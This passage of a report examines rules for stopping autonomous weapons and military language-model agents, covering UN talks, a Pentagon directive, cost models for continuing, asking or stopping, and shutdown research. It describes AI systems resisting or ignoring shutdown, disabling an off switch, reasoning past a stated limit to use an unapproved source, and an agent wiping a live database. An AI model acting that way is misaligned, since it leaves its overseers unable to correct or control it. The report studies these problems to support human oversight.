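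Pakistan made a stronger point, that taking care before an attack is different from being able to restrain the weapon once it is launched. If a rule requires only that a commander judge in good faith, before launch, that an attack will be lawful, the commander can comply even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. The clause partly avoids this problem because it requires the department to have sufficient confidence that the weapon can keep within its limits or stop.

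China called the wording on duration and geographical scope too restrictive and asked to keep only the limit on types of target. It also noted that some small weapons shut down automatically when they lose contact. It proposed that designers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", which would let a state decide that a particular weapon needed neither.

Israel wanted to present all the measures as tools that states may use where appropriate, and it said that the United States and South Korea understood them in the same way. It also proposed allowing a weapon to change its mission parameters as long as the change did not violate the law of war. If the munition extended its own time limit from 40 to 50 minutes and then lawfully hit a radar at minute 45, it would comply with Israel's wording but break the American clause, because the commander intended the attack to end by minute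 40.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the member states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

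Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and under the consensus rule one objection would have been enough to block them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

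Press accounts of the outcome mention no separate decision on deactivation or on time and area limits. The experts had asked the conference to endorse their elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so even an endorsement would have left the wording open to change. Neither the December draft nor the November decision obliges any state to build weapons that stop when they reach a limit.

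Estimates of support for binding rules depend on what people count. According to press reports, about 100 states wanted them soon. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The Red Cross cited 163 states that supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use on both sides, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

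### Binding rules or national policy

States that want a treaty argue that general principles leave too much to each government's discretion. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" make essential safeguards optional, and wanted clear obligations.

Russia holds that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over them. It also claims that these weapons could reduce the harm war does. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and opposes using it as the basis for a binding agreement.

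Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that in a 2025 session the United States maintained that the law of war does not itself require human control. Britain agreed but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law in practice. They can both be right, because a law may require a result without prescribing how to achieve it. The disagreement is then about whether states should have to adopt particular methods, such as limits on time and area, or only show that their attacks are lawful.

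The clause lends some support to national policy, since one government could write a more exact rule about stopping than 128 states have agreed on. But a government can withdraw its own rule quickly, and the update that the White House ordered in June could withdraw this one. A treaty would be harder to change and would also apply to other countries that joined it.

A treaty could contain a version of the clause without requiring constant human control, the requirement in some of the proposals that most worried Israel, Finland and Singapore. China's objection to limits on duration and area would be harder to meet. Without such limits, a weapon could still check whether it had the right type of target, but it would have no boundary or deadline at which to stop.

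## Choosing between continuing, asking and stopping

Whichever rule applies, someone has to decide how much doubt should make a weapon ask its operator or stop. A simpler version of this problem arose in the 1950s with machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision and gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine leaves the character unnamed. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), he set out the best-known version of the problem in 1970, along with the optimal strategy for a machine that has the true probabilities.

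Chow's rule compares the average penalty for answering with the penalty for rejection, which means declining to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. If the most likely answer has probability *q*, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *q*, so the machine should answer only when *q* is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it answers only when the most likely answer has a probability above 80%.

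In the worked example, the munition continues if it classifies a strike as within intent and stops if it classifies the strike as outside intent. Asking the operator takes the place of rejection. The two possible errors differ more in severity than in Chow's simple case, because hitting a bus is much worse than sparing a radar.

### The munition's costs

Let *p* be the probability that a strike would fall outside what the commander and operator intended. As invented figures, suppose that a wrong strike costs 100, the loss of a valid target costs 5 and a question costs 1. The average costs are then:

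- continuing: 100*p*
- stopping: 5(1 − *p*)
- asking: 1, if the operator always answers correctly and in time

Asking has a lower expected loss than continuing once *p* exceeds 1%, and a lower expected loss than stopping until *p* reaches 80%. At minute 38, the munition's software estimates a 60% chance that the object is an air-defence radar. If nothing else is in doubt, *p* is 40%, so the munition should ask.

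But operators make mistakes. If the answer is wrong 10% of the time, asking costs

1 + 0.1 × [100*p* + 5(1 − *p*)] = 1.5 + 9.5*p*

and is the best choice only when *p* is between about 1.7% and 24%. The munition at minute 38 should now stop.

| *p* | Continue | Stop | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 3% | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
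| 10% | 10.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| 40% | 40.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.30 |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.05 |

With these penalties, asking is never the best choice if the operator is wrong more than about 40% of the time. If the operator approves everything, asking is worse than continuing at every value of *p*, because it adds a penalty of 1 and changes nothing. Late answers reduce the value of asking less than wrong ones do. If a quarter of otherwise correct answers arrive too late and the munition then abandons the attack, asking is still best when *p* is between about 2% and 73%.

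If the munition has no radio link, it can only continue or stop, and continuing is the better choice until *p* reaches about 4.8%. Such a munition should therefore stop when the invented detector from the earlier example raises an alarm. Although 84% of that detector's alarms were needless, an alarm means that *p* is about 16%, more than three times the threshold.

The thresholds depend entirely on the penalties. For a system protecting a crewed vehicle, letting a missile through might be as bad as firing at the wrong object. If both carry a penalty of 100 and there is no time to ask, the system should fire until *p* reaches 50%. A single penalty for every wrong strike is crude, because an empty weather station and a full bus would both count as 100.

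### A fixed rule or a balance of costs

Once triggered, the clause forbids the weapon to continue without operator input, whatever the expected losses. Suppose the munition has lost its link and would hit a radar five seconds after minute 40. The software estimates a 3% chance that the commander would object to so short a delay. Continuing has an expected loss of 3 and stopping has an expected loss of 4.85, so a munition that minimized expected loss would dive, but the clause requires it to stop.

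Both approaches rule out a strike that would almost certainly be outside the commander's intent. They conflict when a limit only approximates what the commander wants, as here, or when designers treat slight doubt as inability. In those cases, the fixed rule loses at most 5 per engagement, the value of the target, while mistakenly continuing can lose 100. The fixed rule has no such advantage for the vehicle's defences, where holding fire can also lose 100.

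One argument for a fixed rule is that nobody can rely on the software's estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. Suppose the software of a munition without a link puts *p* at 2% when it is really 10%. The munition continues, with an average loss of 10, when stopping would have given 4.5. If the software instead puts *p* at 10% when it is really 2%, the munition stops, with an average loss of 4.9, when continuing would have given 2. The first mistake adds 5.5 to the average loss and the second adds 2.9, which is a reason to lean towards stopping.

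However, the software does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. The remedy in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* was to use different thresholds for different classes, so rejection can still depend on probabilities.

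This objection is right in principle, but low thresholds take a lot of evidence to check. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 4.8% for some kind of engagement, testers would need about 60 such engagements without a wrong strike. For 1%, they would need about 300. By comparison, the Royal Air Force fired 22 missiles in its 2005 trials of Brimstone. Simulations can add evidence, but only if they resemble the battle.

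A probability may also be unreliable when the object is unlike anything the software has learned. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A signal that fits both a weather radar and an air-defence radar is ambiguous, and more training examples won't help if the two transmit the same signal. A new type of radar is a novelty, and the software may give it a high but worthless confidence score. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejection mechanism based on a model's own confidence is only as good as that confidence measure. A separate filter can reject unfamiliar objects without using the model, but it usually can't detect ambiguity. The munition could use both mechanisms, and it would not need an estimate of *p* to stop when the filter rejected an object.

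Accountability is another reason for a fixed rule. If the munition dives at *p* = 3% and hits a bus, it has worked as designed, because the design accepts three wrong strikes in 100 such cases. An engineer may have chosen the figures 100, 5 and 1 years earlier. Under a fixed rule, an investigator can ask whether the munition continued after it could no longer stay within its limits, and who set those limits.

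A fixed rule can conceal a trade-off between wrong strikes and lost targets. A commander who allows attacks only on objects scored as more than 95% likely to be valid targets is treating a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a lost target, since 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, assuming the scores are accurate. At a threshold of 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. Writing down the weight given to each error would let the commander and the lawyers see this judgment before the attack. Accountability is therefore mainly a reason to have a named person approve the weights.

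A munition is harder to predict under cost-balancing than under a fixed rule. If friendly aircraft enter the box at minute 40, their pilots need to know that the munition will not attack after that. Under cost-balancing, whether it attacks would depend on a number that the software calculates during the flight and the pilots cannot see. The objection to a fixed rule is that an enemy can also predict it and provoke a stop. A fixed rule is also predictable only if its trigger is. Pilots cannot tell in advance what will count as a breach of a limit such as "no excessive harm to civilians", even if the response to a breach is fixed.

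These arguments support setting fixed limits on things a machine can measure and other people rely on, such as time and area, and weighing costs within those limits. The clause allows this because it lets a commander use costs to decide how certain an identification must be and, once triggered, permits either asking or stopping. With the invented costs and an operator who is wrong 10% of the time, the munition would then ask if *p* was below 24% and stop if *p* was higher.

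### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether a machine could defer to a person because deferring serves its own objective, rather than because a fixed rule requires it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to produce whatever is valuable to the person, but unlike the person, it is uncertain how valuable the action is.

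If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, because the person lets good actions proceed and blocks bad ones. Suppose a proper strike is worth 5, a wrong one is worth −100 and switching off is worth 0. If the probability *p* that the strike is wrong is 3%, acting at once is worth 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average. Waiting is worth 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 on average, because the person blocks the wrong strikes.

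The munition's decision model is the same game with a penalty of 1 for each question. Before the penalty, waiting gains 100*p* over acting, so waiting is better only when *p* is above 1%. The original game has no penalty for waiting, but waiting still has no advantage when the robot is certain that the action is good.

Human error weakens the result further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, they derive the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off:

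Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and E[π′] is the average of that slope. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track the true value, but not when the robot has a strong estimate and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

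Designers cannot solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified deferred more but produced less value, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The researchers warn that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

The game also covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. The researchers note that a robot with another source might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Real weapons have cameras and other sensors, so the game is a weak basis for leaving the clause out of a weapon's design.

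### When deference fails

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot should do when the person giving it orders makes mistakes. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to infer what the person wants. In the paper's model, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

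The result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. Milli and colleagues simulated actions with several features. When the robot's model left some of these out, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than the obedient one. Suppose the munition's software represents radar types, positions and times but not buses. If the operator orders it to abort because of a bus, the order looks like a mistake under the software's model.

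Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model accounts for them. If the model often fails to, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did little harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

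The clause allows a weapon to disobey its operator only by stopping. If the operator answers "continue" and the weapon's second sensor then detects a bus, the weapon may still stop, because termination is always permitted. If the operator answers "abort", the weapon must not treat the answer as a mistake and carry on, because it would then be continuing without the input it needs. This keeps some of the benefit of disobedience while ruling out the most dangerous kind.

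*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case in which an action serves two possible goals equally well. A robot that infers goals from such actions cannot become certain which goal the person has, even if the robot has the right model and the person chooses perfectly. The paper links this limit to incorrigibility, meaning resistance to human correction. If an operator's instructions fit two purposes, asking the operator which one they mean may reveal more than watching further instructions would.

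A programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it count a loss as a gain. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 whatever the person orders. This happens in 5% of all games, which adds an average loss of 2.5 per game. The most the person can gain in any game is 2, so every strategy loses on average.

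Adding a shutdown button that the robot may choose to obey does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it gains by ignoring it. When Carey instead hard-coded the robot to obey, the person could order a safe first step and then a shutdown. The result was worth 1 when the robot worked properly and 0 when it was faulty, an average of 0.9. But the large loss returned if the robot could take a route where the button was unavailable. Rewarding the robot for shutting down was also unreliable. A large reward made it shut down even when working properly, and a carefully matched one failed as soon as avoiding the button brought a slight benefit.

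Carey's game is artificial, and he chose its numbers to show that failure is possible, not how common it is, but it supports the clause's approach better than the original off-switch game does. A stopping rule is most useful when the rest of the software is wrong, so it should not depend on that software's estimate of what people want. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the software and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In the munition, this could be a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the clock and position against the limits and forces the munition to pull up when it reaches one. The monitor would not recognise a bus, but it would still work if the targeting software had a sign error.

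### Using conformal prediction to decide when to ask

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan a robot's actions and developed a way to set the threshold for asking without trusting the model's stated confidence. If somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it should ask which one, especially if one is metal.

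The method, called KnowNo, turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, determines which options are probable enough to keep:

1. The researchers collect sample situations, 400 in their experiments, and label the correct option in each.
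2. For each situation they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cutoff. In the basic version, for an 85% success rate, this is the 341st lowest of the 400.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

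Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so that options with a probability of at least 20% remain. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 35%, the robot asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the chosen share of tasks, here 85%. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff to be 99% confident that this held for their particular set of samples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sample task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

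The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate, because a worse model only makes the robot ask for help more often. In a set of kitchen tasks, the system met its 85% target for correct plans with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5, but it asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a real robot arm, the researchers aimed for 75% success and got 74%, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which had the same rate of planning errors in simulation, asked at 72% of steps.

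The guarantee has conditions that would be hard for a weapon to meet. New situations must come from the same distribution as the samples, the person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out its plan. An enemy that uses a new decoy changes the distribution. Operators make mistakes, and a robot that asks for help at more than half of its steps creates many opportunities for error.

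The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. A munition could meet a 99% requirement overall and still fail in most cases where a radar stands beside a road, if such cases were rare among the samples. The method also counts every failure equally, whereas the cost model gives a wrong strike 20 times the weight of a lost target. Designers could calibrate separately for roadside targets or set a stricter requirement for dangerous actions, but each group would need its own labelled samples.

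*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) combines conformal prediction with Chow's technique. It gives error guarantees for classifiers that can decline to answer, without assuming a particular probability distribution. This addresses Chow's need for accurate probabilities, but an operator must still handle the rejected cases, and none is available when the radio link is down.

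## Applying the rule to language-model agents

The kitchen robots ask for help because their designers wanted them to. The clause requires a language-model agent used by the U.S. military to stop or ask an operator only if the directive applies to that agent, and the directive does not apply to most language-model agents.

### What the directive excludes

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to most language-model agents. Three of the seven exclusions in paragraph 1.1.b rule them out: cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The other four concern mines, unexploded ordnance and munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand.

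Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks computer networks, is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls "an agent workforce". He said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of the agents' work "right now", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. His staff review daily and weekly what the agents may do alone. The directive would not stop the command from dropping the human check. It covers a munition that blows up an enemy radar but not an agent that disables the same radar by hacking its computer.

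The exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems is harder to apply. The directive uses the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency. A launcher's fire-control computer is plainly part of such a system, but a language model on a distant server may not be, because the launcher can fire without it.

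### Agents in American targeting

The Pentagon is already introducing agents close to this boundary. In January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set up Agent Network, a project to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The project's launch announcement on 25 June, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, was more modest. It described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". Officials said the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses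 as military decision-making and predictive targeting. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) planned to deploy "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

The assurance about human decisions can be true even if agents decide a great deal. If an agent finds 60 radars and shows the commander five, the commander selects from those five. In the directive's terms, the agent has only pointed out possible targets, but it has also kept the other 55 from the commander.

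The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. According to Bloomberg News, it also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any.

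### Four kinds of agent

An agent that only summarises intelligence is not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply to it, even if a summary leads to a strike. Suppose the agent condenses 200 reports about a radar site and omits the one that mentions a clinic next door. The commander may then order an attack that they would not have ordered after reading all the reports. The clause governs only the munition used in that attack.

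In some settings the directive covers an agent that ranks possible targets for a person, and in others it probably does not. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for "prioritizing selected targets". Ranking software that is part of a ship's combat system falls under this definition but does not require senior review. The same software on a headquarters network is probably a planning tool, outside the directive. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-based command software, lets users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes in one interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A lawyer could describe it either as an information-management tool or as a component of every weapon it helps to direct.

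People disagree most about an agent that assigns weapons to targets a person has already approved. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. The list is open-ended, so it would also cover matching launchers to approved targets. If an officer reads the agent's proposal and issues the order, the agent has arguably only drafted a plan. But if launchers carry out its assignments directly, it functions as a fire-control computer, and the fact that it contains a language model is little reason to treat it differently.

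The directive covers the munition even when it does not cover the agent directing it. If the agent gives the munition the wrong area, the munition does not comply with the clause even if it stays within that area. To have sufficient confidence in the munition, the department would also need confidence in whatever sets its limits. That gives officials a reason to examine the agent, but it does not require the agent itself to stop or ask for operator input.

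An agent that selects targets and releases weapons without further intervention by an operator meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. A drone that attacks only the target it receives is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected that target, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If an agent selects the target, the agent and the drone together form an autonomous system, even though the agent is only software. That system needs senior review unless an exemption applies, such as the one for supervised defence of ships and bases.

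Whether an agent is assigning or selecting depends on what the officer approved. If the officer approved only a class, such as "the air-defence radars in the northern sector", an agent that decides which radars to attack is selecting targets.

### Whether to change the definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. They point out that the directive's test concerns what a system does, not what it consists of, although people read it with drones and munitions in mind. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike could meet the same test.

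Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through software called Delta. Bondar and Mande also cite the June presidential memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. They argue that a definition covering only the munition leaves out the layer where the decision to strike is made.

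This is good evidence that the software matters, but not that it already selects and attacks targets unaided. Bondar and Mande expect that to happen "soon". They report that a typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack.

The paper proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. It says the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than the proposed definition.

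| What the agent does | 2023 directive | CSIS's definition | CSIS's broader statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises intelligence | Outside | Outside | Inside, if a summary can lead to a strike |
| Ranks targets for a person | Inside only as part of a weapon system | No change | Inside |
| Assigns weapons to approved targets | Disputed | No change | Inside |
| Selects targets and releases weapons | Inside | Inside, more explicitly | Inside |

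The proposed definition mostly spells out what the directive already implies about agents that release weapons. It does not cover ranking or assigning agents, because a person still selects the targets. The broader statement would cover them, but it might also cover an agent that schedules fuel for bombers. If all of these counted as autonomous weapons, senior officials would have to review large numbers of office tools.

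A smaller change might do more to apply the clause to agents. The clause already covers semi-autonomous weapons, so the department could state that software is part of a weapon system when it sends targets, limits or firing orders to a weapon. An agent that assigned targets to weapons would then have to end the engagement or seek operator input, but it would not need senior review as long as people selected the targets.

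Just Security recommends narrower changes. It wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and to specify which category each new use of AI in the kill chain belongs to. A clearer rule on target groups would also help with agents, since it would settle whether approving "the radars in the northern sector" counts as selecting targets. The article partly shares CSIS's diagnosis, because it expects that autonomy may come to lie in a mesh of connected platforms, which would make definitions that focus on a single weapon harder to apply.

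Just Security proposes classifying systems by operational context, which suits agents better than a list of products would. The same language model can summarise reports or assign munitions, depending on the tools somebody connects it to, whereas a munition's function is harder to change. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* warns of a related risk that rules written for narrow applications can miss how agents change authority and accountability across an organisation. Officials would therefore need to reassess an agent's category whenever its tools or permissions change, even if the model stays the same.

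### Rules for agents outside the directive

The Pentagon's 2020 principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate misbehaving AI systems also covers agents that are not weapons. In its June memorandum, the White House ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days. That policy could require agents to stop or ask for operator input when they reach their limits, but the memorandum does not call for this.

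The department's non-binding guidelines on responsible AI also apply beyond weapons. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, KJZZ reported.

Military staff are also building their own agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official described keeping track of every agent's performance as a major challenge. According to the article, governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This account comes from one official, who did not work on Agent Network.

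### Translating the clause

The armed forces could still adopt the clause as a design rule for agents that the directive does not cover. A version for agents might read:

> An agent will complete each consequential action, or chain of actions, within its written authorisation. If it cannot, or cannot tell whether it can, it will end the chain or obtain a decision from a named person with authority before continuing.

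The words about being unable to determine close the gap over doubt in the original trigger.

**Engagement.** An action is consequential if it is hard to undo or if other people or programs will rely on it. Reading a report normally does not count, while changing a target list, reserving a munition or sending an order does. The rule must also cover sequences of actions, because an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless. For example, if other software sends every draft marked "final" to a firing unit, an agent can start an attack by copying coordinates into a draft and marking it "final".

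**Constraints.** The authorisation would list the data the agent may use, the records it may change, the people it may contact and its deadline. Ordinary software can enforce much of this. If the agent preparing the list of radar sites has no password for the unapproved database, it cannot use that database, however good its reasons seem. Other limits, such as "do not alarm the allies", depend on how the model interprets them, because software cannot enforce them in the same way.

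The limits have to come from the commander and the operator. A commercial model may also refuse a task because its maker trained it to, which looks like termination but applies the maker's limits, which can conflict with those of the commander and operator. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or prevent the use of AI systems that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Bloomberg News reported that Anthropic, an American AI company, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force. A stopping rule for agents should therefore require a record of whose limit caused each stop.

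**Termination.** Stopping an agent's model does not stop other agents that are working on parts of its task, so the agent must recall those subtasks and confirm that they have ended. It must also leave records consistent. If it stops after deleting a radar's old position but before entering the new one, the radar disappears from the list. Databases can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Emails and phone calls cannot be grouped this way, so the agent would have to send a correction.

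Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about a business whose agent had wiped a live database. He warned of a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The logbook matters most for termination, because nobody can undo a chain of actions without a record of it. The directive already requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

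**Operator input.** As under the original clause, the answer must come from a person. The June memorandum is consistent with this reading, because it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". The person must also have authority over the matter being decided. A munition's operator is usually easy to identify, but the captain who gives an agent a task may have no authority over many of the systems it uses. The authorisation should therefore name the person responsible for each kind of decision and a deputy to act when that person is away.

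Asking an operator for input usually causes fewer problems for a language-model agent than for a munition. A munition in flight may crash if it has to wait 20 minutes for an answer, but a planning agent can wait that long unless someone needs the plan sooner.

### Two orders that conflict

Suppose an agent is preparing a strike plan and must deliver a draft to Major Ortiz by 12:30. At 08:00 the corps ordered three air-defence radars destroyed before 14:00, when friendly aircraft will cross the area. At 11:30 a brigade under the corps banned strikes within 500 metres of the river road until 16:00, because an aid convoy is using it. At 12:10 the agent discovers that the third radar is 300 metres from the road.

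The agent could follow the latest order and drop the third radar, or follow the higher headquarters' order and keep it. Either choice might be wrong, since the corps may not know about the convoy and the brigade may not know about the aircraft. The agent could also schedule the third strike for 16:05, which respects the ban but is two hours too late for the pilots. Ortiz would see no sign of the conflict in any of these plans.

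No plan satisfies both orders, so the agent cannot complete the plan within its authorisation. Under the translated clause, it must therefore ask or stop. Ortiz cannot overrule the corps, so the agent must put the question to someone who can settle it, such as the corps operations chief. It should give the two orders with their times and sources, the distance from the radar to the road, and what will happen if no answer arrives by 12:30.

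By then the planning agent has delegated work to two other agents. One has reserved three munitions, and the other has asked for the airspace to be closed from 13:15. If the operations chief does not answer, the planning agent must recall both agents, cancel the munitions reservation and withdraw the airspace request. Air controllers may already have sent a medical helicopter on a longer route, and withdrawing the request may not put it back on course, so the agent must also tell them that the strike is off. It must also mark the draft as incomplete, in case somebody opens the file at 13:00 and mistakes it for the plan.

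The wording does not settle whether the agent may keep planning the strikes on the other two radars while it waits. The agent must pause if the whole plan is one chain, but if each strike is a separate chain, it may continue, which saves time. However, destroying two radars could warn the crew of the third and still leave the aircraft exposed. The commander should decide this when writing the authorisation.

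The agent in this example can find the conflict by comparing two sentences, but other conflicts appear only after a calculation. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten munitions to ten targets, one to each, and a planner may need a systematic search to establish that none of them meets every limit on range, timing and airspace. Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, who argues that language models perform a limited number of operations for each piece of text they produce, so they cannot be trusted with tasks that need more. His argument is a reason not to let the model judge by itself whether a plan is possible. An agent can pass the search to ordinary software, which can prove that no pairing works. The model must still turn the orders into the right limits, and if it leaves out the ban near the road, the software will approve an unlawful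 or unwanted plan.

### Where the translation breaks down

A munition's engagement ends when the warhead takes effect or the munition abandons the attack. An agent's work often has no such end. The strike plan stays in a folder after the agent has finished, and an officer may use it the next day, after the radars have moved. The agents in Agent Network continuously scan for new information, so they never complete a task in the ordinary sense. Designers could treat each option an agent presents as a separate chain that ends when a person accepts the option, rejects it or lets it expire. An expiry time would stop people from using old options, but somebody would have to choose it, and a lorry-mounted radar can move within minutes.

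Intent given in prose causes a different problem, because a language model can reason that a limit does not apply. The munition cannot do this with its 40-minute limit. If an officer restricts an agent to approved sources, the model may infer that the purpose is accuracy, find an accurate source that nobody has approved, and conclude that using it serves the officer's intent. A human subordinate might earn praise for this, but the clause forbids it on its narrower reading.

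The White House memorandum does little to protect against such reasoning. It calls for AI systems to be steerable, and defines this as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A highly steerable agent could still exceed a limit in order to achieve its objective. Experiments are needed to establish how often current models do this and how often they notice that an order is unclear.

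The hardest problem is that errors can spread long before anyone fires. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each has a 98% chance of passing on correct information. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the final plan is correct is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For example, an agent that reads reports might give last week's position for a radar that has since moved. The next agent ranks that position as a target, and another assigns a munition to it. Each stays within its own authorisation, so none has a reason to stop, and the munition flies to the radar's old position.

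The Pentagon responds that a human decides before any strike. That person can catch errors visible in the options on the screen, but cannot tell last week's position from today's unless the display includes the date and source. A rule for agents would therefore have to require each agent to pass on any uncertainty along with its results. If the first agent marks the position as seven days old, a later agent can compare that age with a limit and ask the operator for input if the position is too old.

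Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software might check planned targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. If the map showed a school at the radar's supposed position, the planning agent would have a definite reason to stop or ask. The check would work only if it used information that the earlier agents had not filtered.

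## How language-model agents behave when orders are unclear

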